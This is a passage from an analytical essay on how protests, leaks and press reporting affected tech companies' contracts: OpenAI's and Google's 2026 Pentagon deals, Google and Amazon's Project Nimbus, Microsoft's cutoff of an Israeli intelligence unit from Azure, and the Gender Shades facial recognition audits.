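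Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026 federal district judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

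Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the dispute is still unresolved. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's deal and the backlash

As Anthropic's deadline approached, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged the leaders of both companies to put aside their rivalry and join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Almost 500 employees signed it, according to Townhall. The signatories were trying to prevent displacement. If every leading company held to the same limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing supplier.

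OpenAI signed a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he supported Anthropic's limits, which made the timing look worse. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and critics chalked graffiti on the pavement outside the company's offices. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, that Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time.

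A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It had begun some weeks earlier over other grievances, but the Pentagon deal gave it a much larger audience. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, reportedly recorded a 295% jump in American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app from one day to the next.

The rise in uninstalls is easy to overrate because the figure covers a single day and doesn't include how many people left or how many of them were paying users. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and some of those users may have come back. The figure is still better evidence than a survey in which people say they are boycotting a product, because it records something they did. The uninstalls also came at a bad time for OpenAI, when a direct competitor was gaining users from the same dispute.

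On Monday 2 March, three days after signing, OpenAI announced additions to the agreement. Altman admitted in a memo to staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had approached the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering about the changes, and the two sides agreed on them after "widespread backlash", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The evidence that outside pressure mattered is fairly good, since the change came quickly, addressed the main complaint and followed an admission that the first version had gone wrong.

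It is much less clear whose pressure led to the concession. Employees, customers and legal critics all objected over the same weekend. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it had become clear that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways in which AI could enable legal surveillance. This suggests that executives also learned something about their own contract, which can happen without employees threatening to resign or customers threatening to cancel. The concession was also smaller than the open letter had demanded. OpenAI kept the deal, which still allowed the government to use the models for all lawful purposes.

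### What the added wording binds

The first version of the agreement already contained limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes a passage that ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in line with existing law. Tying the limit to existing law weakened it, because American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers and use an AI system to assemble them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

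The first part of the addition provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", including the Constitution and two statutes, OpenAI's technology "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second part records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

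Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the change "a significant improvement" in its treatment of surveillance, but said it did not address autonomous weapons or claim to. Other legal experts Nolan cited questioned how enforceable the limits were, and some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them.

Their doubts are understandable given the wording. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make it arguable whether the ban covers surveillance that starts with a foreign target but also sweeps in Americans. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban must satisfy those laws, or that it prohibits only what they already prohibit. The explicit mention of commercial data counts against the second reading, because buying such data is often lawful and the mention would otherwise add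 little. A court might well agree, but neither OpenAI's staff nor the public can be certain that it would.

The published extract of the contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could relax that requirement. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The extract gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy" in general. As a safeguard, the company relies more on supplying its models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

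As of 3 March, the parties had not formally signed the new wording. By September, an OpenAI spokesperson had told The Intercept that the signed agreement contained the company's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI has not released the full contract, so outsiders cannot check the claim against its text.

### Later changes to OpenAI's contract

Documents that came out in September 2026 included a version of OpenAI's contract describing "mission models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. This seems hard to reconcile with the company's assurance in February that it would not supply models with their guardrails off.

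OpenAI said it had rejected the clause, which came from an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the final agreement did not include it. A government lawyer confirmed to reporters that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appeared in any active contract with the company, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, had asked for final documents only, and none of the documents it received was labeled "draft". The contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

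If the denials are true, OpenAI resisted a demand that would have weakened its safeguards, although the public learned of it only through a journalist's lawsuit.

OpenAI had also presented its security-cleared engineers as a check on misuse, because they would stay "in the loop". But the same documents include an amendment, dated 27 February, under which engineers would help government staff use the system and the company could send them to "warfighting support settings". These engineers might notice misuse, but their main job is to make the system work for the military.

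The end date of OpenAI's original prototype agreement has since moved from June 2026 to June 2027, according to the contract database HigherGov. The March promises about intelligence agencies also did not cover everything the company sells to the armed forces. Jack Poulson, the researcher who left Google over Dragonfly, found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which was active when the company announced the new wording. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson points out that one officer has headed both Cyber Command and the NSA. But Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not by itself contradict OpenAI's statement.

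### Google's classified deal

Google's own negotiations became a public dispute in late April. On 27 April employees sent Pichai a letter asking the company to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter: "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power".

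They objected to classified work in particular because Google's staff cannot see what happens on a classified network, so they cannot check whether the military is respecting a limit. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London who signed the letter, said managers mostly answered such worries by asking staff to trust them to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg.

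The next day, The Information reported that Google had signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says the news came only hours after the letter. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*, whose title quotes a DeepMind scientist's reaction, reports that Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

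Google's terms gave the company less control than OpenAI's appeared to. They describe domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, only as uses the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for". "Should not" may express only a hope, since contracts normally use "shall not" to create a duty. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock said that Google's deal lacked even OpenAI's contractual guarantee on surveillance. Google also had to adjust its safety filters if they blocked lawful government use. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

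The deal also denied Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported that a company spokesperson defended the deal as "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and said Google still opposed using AI for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee.

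By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures. An internal memo said that Google "proudly" works with the US military, but it did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Another DeepMind researcher, who spoke to Nolan anonymously, by then hoped only to get leaders to "at least commit to more transparency". There is no report that Google changed the terms, so the protest did not reach even the second of the five levels.

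Liguori resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, and began to question her position when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. In a resignation letter to the whole laboratory, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). This was exit in Hirschman's sense, after voice had failed. One departure six months after the deal did Google little harm, though her letter may encourage others to speak or leave.

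### Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

Both Google protests took place under the same chief executive, which makes them easier to compare. The later one was much smaller. The Maven letter's nearly 5,000 signatures represented almost 6% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees in spring 2018, while the 1,000 signatures in 2026 represented about 0.5% of a workforce more than twice that size. But the Maven letter circulated for months before Google gave way, whereas the 2026 signers went public one day before the press reported that Google had signed the agreement.

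Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees' leverage, and that Google made organising harder by closing many of its internal forums. Some companies also believe that AI may be able to replace engineers, which weakens engineers' leverage further.

Conceding had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could leave Maven without government punishment, but by 2026 it could point to Anthropic's example to argue that rejecting the "any lawful use" term would bring serious legal and business risks. The market for military AI had grown much larger too. The Next Web reported that the 2026 defence budget set aside $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, so a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon stood to lose far more than a $9 million pilot.

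Google's managers had also seen more protests follow their first concession. Within five months of the Maven decision, employees were protesting against Dragonfly and walking out over sexual misconduct. Kim said in 2018 that "people feel their power now", which an executive could easily read as a warning. No public document shows that these later protests influenced the decision in 2026, but they are the kind of downside that F represents.

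A refusal by Google would probably also have changed less than during the Maven dispute. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), by Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among them. Executives could now accurately tell staff that the Pentagon would have the technology whatever Google did, which had been only a prediction during the Maven dispute.

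### Why OpenAI changed its contract and Google did not

OpenAI and Google were in the same industry, negotiated with the same customer and signed within nine weeks of each other, but they differed in several ways besides the protests.

| | OpenAI, February to March | Google, April to May |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Keep firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Refuse all classified work |
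| How people learned of the deal | The company announced it and published some of the wording | Through the press; the staff memo did not acknowledge it |
| Timing | Hours after the government moved against Anthropic | After OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Customers' reaction | A cancellation campaign and a reported surge in uninstalls | Much less public attention |
| Result | Added limits on domestic surveillance | No reported change |

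OpenAI's deal was far more visible than Google's. Altman announced it himself, when news coverage of a rival's refusal was at its height and shortly after he had endorsed that rival's limits. This would fit King and Soule's finding that protests do more damage when they reveal something unexpected. By late April, another AI company accepting the Pentagon's terms was no longer much of a surprise. Some Google employees did not know about the letter because the company had said so little about the negotiations. One DeepMind researcher suspected that Google hoped people had "moved on" after the anger at OpenAI.

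OpenAI was also more vulnerable to a customer boycott than Google. ChatGPT is its best-known product, and a dissatisfied user could switch to Claude in minutes. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so boycotting it effectively would mean giving up its search engine, email and perhaps a phone. A boycott of its Gemini chatbot alone would be easier to organise but would threaten a smaller part of the business.

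The demands differed in how much they required each company to give up, which may explain the outcomes as much as the pressure did. OpenAI could satisfy some of its critics by adding a clause on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had told the company that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so the clause ruled out little that officials said they wanted. Google could not meet its employees' main demand without giving up the whole deal.

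Yet Google could also have offered a smaller concession, as it did on arbitration in 2018, and apparently did not. OpenAI said in February that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. By April officials had accepted firmer wording on surveillance from one supplier, so Google could at least have asked for it. Google's contract lacked such a guarantee, which suggests that its executives felt little need for one. This is probably the best evidence in the comparison that public pressure made a difference at OpenAI. It is indirect, because the Pentagon may have been more flexible in early March, when it had just broken with Anthropic and needed a replacement quickly.

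Two companies are too few to separate these influences. Visibility, customer pressure, timing and a demand that was easier to meet all favoured the protesters at OpenAI, and nearly all of these factors worked against those at Google. It is unclear whether OpenAI's employees, or the customers who uninstalled its product, would have won the amendment alone. The comparison does show that a letter from several hundred specialists, some of them senior, is not enough on its own. Many of the Google signers were AI researchers, so this is some evidence against the more hopeful reading of Belfield's forecast, in which such specialists keep their bargaining power.

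The effect on military operations is even harder to establish. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets, even after Hegseth had ordered the military to stop using them. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If Amodei, whose company refused the Pentagon's terms, does not know how the military uses its models, employees at OpenAI and Google have little chance of checking whether the military observes their companies' limits.

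## What did protest change in cloud contracts with Israel?

Staff at Google and Amazon have campaigned since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, without any visible effect on it. Microsoft, however, disabled some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, seven weeks after journalists reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. All three companies faced protests by their own employees, so protest alone cannot explain the difference.

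### What Project Nimbus supplies

A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power in its data centres, along with software that customers can run there. In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, to provide cloud services to its public bodies and build data centres in the country. The contract is worth $1.2 billion. Google has described it as a seven-year deal that could last up to 23 years.

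Google and its critics disagree about how much of this work is military. Google says Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Israel's Finance Ministry announced in 2021 that the deal would serve the "defense establishment" (The Intercept, 2024). Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that training materials leaked in 2022 showed Israeli ministries, including defence, had access to Google's full range of cloud AI tools, such as face detection and object tracking.

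Other evidence suggests that Nimbus has had military uses, which access alone does not prove. In February 2024, four months into the war in Gaza, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate said that "phenomenal things are happening in battle because of the Nimbus public cloud". The Nimbus contract also requires Google and Amazon to sell cloud services to two leading Israeli weapons firms, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. The Intercept (2025) obtained financial data and emails showing that Amazon supplied both firms with software in 2024 and 2025.

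The contract limits what either company could concede. Breese reports that neither may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. In October 2025 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published more details from leaked Finance Ministry documents. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that the companies may not suspend Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israel demanded such controls because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza, according to The Wire's version of the investigation.

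The leaked documents also describe a "winking mechanism". Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* explains that when either company gives Israeli data to a foreign government, it sends the Finance Ministry a payment corresponding to that country's telephone code. Israel would then know about the request even if a foreign court had ordered the company to keep it secret. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

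Google has often answered critics by saying that Israeli ministries must obey its terms of service. If the leaked contract is accurate, Google could have to keep supplying a customer even after discovering that it had broken those terms.

### The No Tech for Apartheid campaign

In October 2021 Google and Amazon workers published an anonymous letter in The Guardian condemning Nimbus. The letter grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that the advocacy groups Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change helped launch. Its supporters have demonstrated at conferences and outside company offices. In April 2024 dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and occupied the office of Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian. Google fired about 50 people over the following days.

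The campaign has also tried to keep potential recruits from joining the companies. By June 2024, more than 1,100 students and young workers from over 120 universities had pledged not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon while Nimbus continued. Such a pledge is easy to sign, and nobody knows how many of the signers would have received an offer.

The Nimbus contract is still running after five years, and neither Google nor Amazon has announced any change to it. The Intercept observed in 2024 that Amazon had mostly stayed silent, while Google tended to play down or deny the contract's military side. The campaign has not clearly reached even acknowledgement on the scale of results set out earlier.

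Google's executives probably already knew of the protesters' objection when the company signed its cloud contract with Israel. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, at least four months before the signing, Google's own lawyers had worried that its services could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank.

### Microsoft's first review

No Azure for Apartheid is a similar campaign by current and former Microsoft workers against the sale of Azure, the company's cloud platform, to the Israeli military. Its members were already protesting outside Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, in May 2024. The dispute became more prominent in February 2025, when the Associated Press (AP) reported that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, as Fortune recounts.

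On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) published a statement on its work in Israel, which it said responded to concerns from employees and the public. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

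Microsoft said in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds, so the reviews did not cover either. Protesters had obtained an explanation and an admission that the relationship existed, but no change in it. A few days later, a Microsoft engineer interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella's keynote speech at Build.

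### The August 2025 investigation

On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the American NSA, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It traces the project to a 2021 meeting between Nadella and Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, after which engineers from both sides built a separate, customised area within Azure.

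Before then, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could keep the calls of whole populations and search them later. Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used these calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* puts the intercepted calls at 8,000 terabytes.

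Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's findings soon contradicted that denial.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions belonging to a unit within the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but sources familiar with the decision identified it as Unit 8200.

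### What caused Microsoft's decision?

| Date in 2025 | Event | Kind of pressure or response |
|---|---|---|
| February | AP reports on the military's growing use of Microsoft products | Disclosure |
| 15 May | Microsoft reports no evidence of misuse | Company response |
| From 19 May | Protesters disrupt the Build conference | Staff and public protest |
| July | 60 investors ask Microsoft to review its oversight of customers | Investor pressure |
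| 6 August | Three outlets report on Unit 8200's archive of calls | Disclosure |
| 15 August | Microsoft opens a second review | Company response |
| 19 August | Activists protest on Microsoft's campus in Redmond | Staff and public protest |
| Late August | Protesters occupy Smith's office | Staff and public protest |
| 25 September | Microsoft disables some services | Changed decision |

The evidence for press disclosure is the strongest. Microsoft opened the second review nine days after the article and gave the article as its reason, and the services it disabled matched what the article had described. Smith thanked The Guardian, saying that its outside sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without looking at a customer's private content. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reproduces a passage in which The Guardian said the decision resulted "directly"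 from its own investigation.

But disclosure had not been enough in February, when the AP reported that the military used Azure to compile the results of mass surveillance (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*). Microsoft's first review still found nothing wrong. The August article gave a unit, a location and a quantity of data, which investigators could check against company records. Microsoft called the new allegations "additional and precise".

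The stronger evidence that staff pressure mattered comes from before August. Microsoft said in May that employees' concerns were one reason for its first review. Halverson's *Microsoft launches formal review into Gaza surveillance claims* described months of pressure from employees and activists before the second review. Smith addressed the September announcement to staff and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject. The occupation of Smith's office cannot have prompted the second review, which was already under way. It may have made executives want a quick result, but no public evidence shows that it did.

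Protest had also failed to change any contract before the August article appeared. Its main contribution may have been to get Microsoft to state publicly in May that it had looked for misuse and found none. The article was more damaging because it contradicted that statement less than three months later.

Staff may have influenced the disclosure. The reporters relied partly on internal documents and on sources at Microsoft, though it is unknown whether any of those sources had links to the campaign. If insiders leaked the documents because they objected to the work, crediting the press instead of employees would be misleading.

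Investors probably mattered less. The 60 who wrote in July held $80 million in shares, a tiny part of a company worth more than $3 trillion, and shareholders did not vote on a related proposal until December. Microsoft later listed shareholders, employees and the public among those who had raised concerns.

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so once the company had found evidence of such use, continuing to provide the service would have meant knowingly ignoring its own rule. Enforcing the terms also let Microsoft limit its action to one customer's accounts, without judging the war or the rest of the ministry's business. Smith told staff that Microsoft was "not a government or a country".

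European law may have added to the pressure. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing similar legislation. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. No public document shows that European law decided the matter, but the possibility of such orders makes it harder to credit informal pressure alone.

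The participants' explanations should be treated with some caution. Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had dismissed, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win", but a campaign needs victories to keep its supporters. Newspapers also like to show that their reporting has consequences. Microsoft was dismissing protesters that summer and had good reason not to suggest that occupying an office works. It thanked The Guardian instead, which gave staff less encouragement to make further demands.

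Microsoft's decision most likely had several causes. Protests had made the subject a problem for the company and led it to issue a public denial, reporters then published evidence that the denial was wrong, and the terms of service allowed a limited remedy. Without the August article, Microsoft would probably not have acted in September. It is much less certain that the protests were necessary, since a report of mass surveillance on European servers might have forced a review anyway.

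### What the decision left in place

Nasr also said that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit", and that most of its contract with the military remained intact. Smith confirmed that cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft declined to tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of the military's hundreds of Azure subscriptions.

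Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision "an important first step". The day after the announcement, Human Rights Watch and five other organisations wrote to Microsoft asking it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end any that contributed to abuses.

By then the recordings had apparently left the Dutch data centre. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* describes a hasty transfer after the August article. Sources named AWS as a possible destination, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that, according to Israeli military officials, Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up its data.

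An Israeli security official told the AP that Microsoft's decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials would have reason to say this even if it were untrue, because admitting damage would encourage other suppliers to follow Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security. Moving thousands of terabytes and rebuilding the tools around them must have taken some work. But if the unit kept its data and found another host, any protection for Palestinians was probably brief, and there is no good evidence that Microsoft's change of decision reduced harm.

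### Why Microsoft could act and the Nimbus companies did not

The sums do not explain the difference very well. In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If Google and Amazon split Nimbus evenly, each would receive $600 million over seven years. These amounts are of the same order of magnitude and small for companies of this size. Microsoft also disabled only part of its services, so it may have given up much less than it had hoped to earn.

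The differences between the companies' contracts explain more. Microsoft describes its relationship with the defence ministry as a "standard commercial relationship", under which its usual terms of service applied and it could suspend a customer who broke them. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google or Amazon would breach a government contract by suspending service in the same way. They would risk a lawsuit as well as the loss of revenue, and could not present the suspension as routine enforcement of their rules.

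Globes reports that Microsoft also bid for the Nimbus contract, lost to Google and Amazon, and challenged the result in court before withdrawing. If Microsoft had won on the same terms, it might not have been free to disable anything under that contract.

Detailed leaks have also come out about both Nimbus companies, so disclosure alone does not distinguish them from Microsoft. But the most detailed Nimbus leak concerned the contract's secret terms, while the August article described a specific use that Microsoft's rules prohibited. Three companies are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from the contracts and how much from the kind of evidence available.

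Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may avoid relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. They could also demand terms like those in Nimbus, which would prevent suppliers from cutting off service as Microsoft did. A successful protest at one company could therefore make later contracts harder to challenge.

### Microsoft in 2026

Microsoft completed its inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the factual findings unchanged and does not mention restoring the disabled services. It confirms that the ministry still buys software, professional services, Azure and AI.

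The summary sets out five areas for improvement. Microsoft is changing how it reviews national security work before signing contracts, and how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. It also promises regular policy reviews and better guidance for staff. The fifth measure gives employees more ways to report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, including an anonymous channel that has existed since autumn 2025. These steps could help staff raise the next case earlier, but none ends a sale or gives employees a vote on one.

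The Decoder points out two gaps in Microsoft's public summary. Investigators never examined the contents of the military's data, because Microsoft had ruled out looking at customer content. The summary also omits staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The head of the Israeli branch had left, and Microsoft had temporarily put the branch under its French business, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure*. That article, citing Globes, says an internal investigation had found further violations in the branch's work with the government and that Microsoft feared trouble with European regulators. Several managers in the branch's government division reportedly left as well, according to the news agency JNS. If these reports are right, the affair had larger consequences inside the company than the summary shows.

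No Azure for Apartheid disrupted every day of the 2026 Build conference, held the same week, and then dismissed the inquiry as a whitewash, according to *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* (HG, 2026).

### Google and Amazon in 2026

Google faced protest from potential recruits as well as employees. *Google und Israel* (Israelnetz, 2026) reports that graduating students walked out of a speech by Sundar Pichai in June over the company's ties with Israel. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had first tried to persuade colleagues. Breese reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and that Google deleted links she had posted to articles containing the word "genocide", citing a policy on aggressive language. In October the Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reported that a group of DeepMind employees had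 resigned over sales of AI for military use and that others were preparing to leave. Google later told its British staff that it would not enforce a clause against criticism by former employees, but it did not change Nimbus.

Amazon received less attention until late in the year. In July, Palestinian activists protested against its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, at the "AI for Good" summit in Geneva, according to the OECD's *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (2026). In mid-November, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the war to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* adds that the military department responsible had reportedly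 notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. A petition by Amazon workers against such sales was circulating on the day the news broke, according to a post by the activist Herzallah (2026).

AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. In May 2025, Microsoft said something similar about parts of the ministry's computing, but its second review found evidence in financial records, internal documents and emails without opening any of the customer's files. Amazon could search its own records in the same way, starting with the reported notice from 2024. But if the photographs fall under Nimbus, the leaked terms suggest that Amazon could not suspend the service even if it found a breach. By early December, Amazon had not announced a review or any change.

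## What did campaigns change in facial recognition and immigration enforcement?

Campaigners in the United States began objecting to Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, in 2018. That year, two researchers showed that face analysis software from three other companies made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and all three companies improved their software within months. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of facial recognition software to the police. Campaigns against suppliers to the immigration authorities have succeeded mainly where the company had little to lose.

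### The Gender Shades audit

In an algorithmic audit, outsiders feed a system chosen inputs and count its errors, without needing the company's permission or code. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial services that label a face as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed better test photographs. About 80% of the people in one standard collection and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a product could score well on either while often failing on darker faces. The researchers assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers then grouped the six types into lighter and darker.

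In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested portraits on services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. The services identified gender correctly in 88 to 94% of faces, but error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Poor photographs could not fully explain this gap, because the same pattern appeared within the South African portraits alone, where lighting and pose were most consistent.

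The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Naming several competitors at once gave each a reason to fix its product before the others did. Gebru, one of the researchers, was working at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft was one of the companies tested.

### Companies named and not named

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same portraits and added two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

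| Error rate | Named in first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |

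Retesting only Microsoft would have shown an improvement but not its cause. Face analysis was getting better generally, and Microsoft might have released the same update anyway. Amazon and Kairos make that explanation less likely, because they sold similar products in the same market, and those products still made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than those of any named company. FedScoop called them "a kind of control group". None of the other cases so far has had a comparable group.

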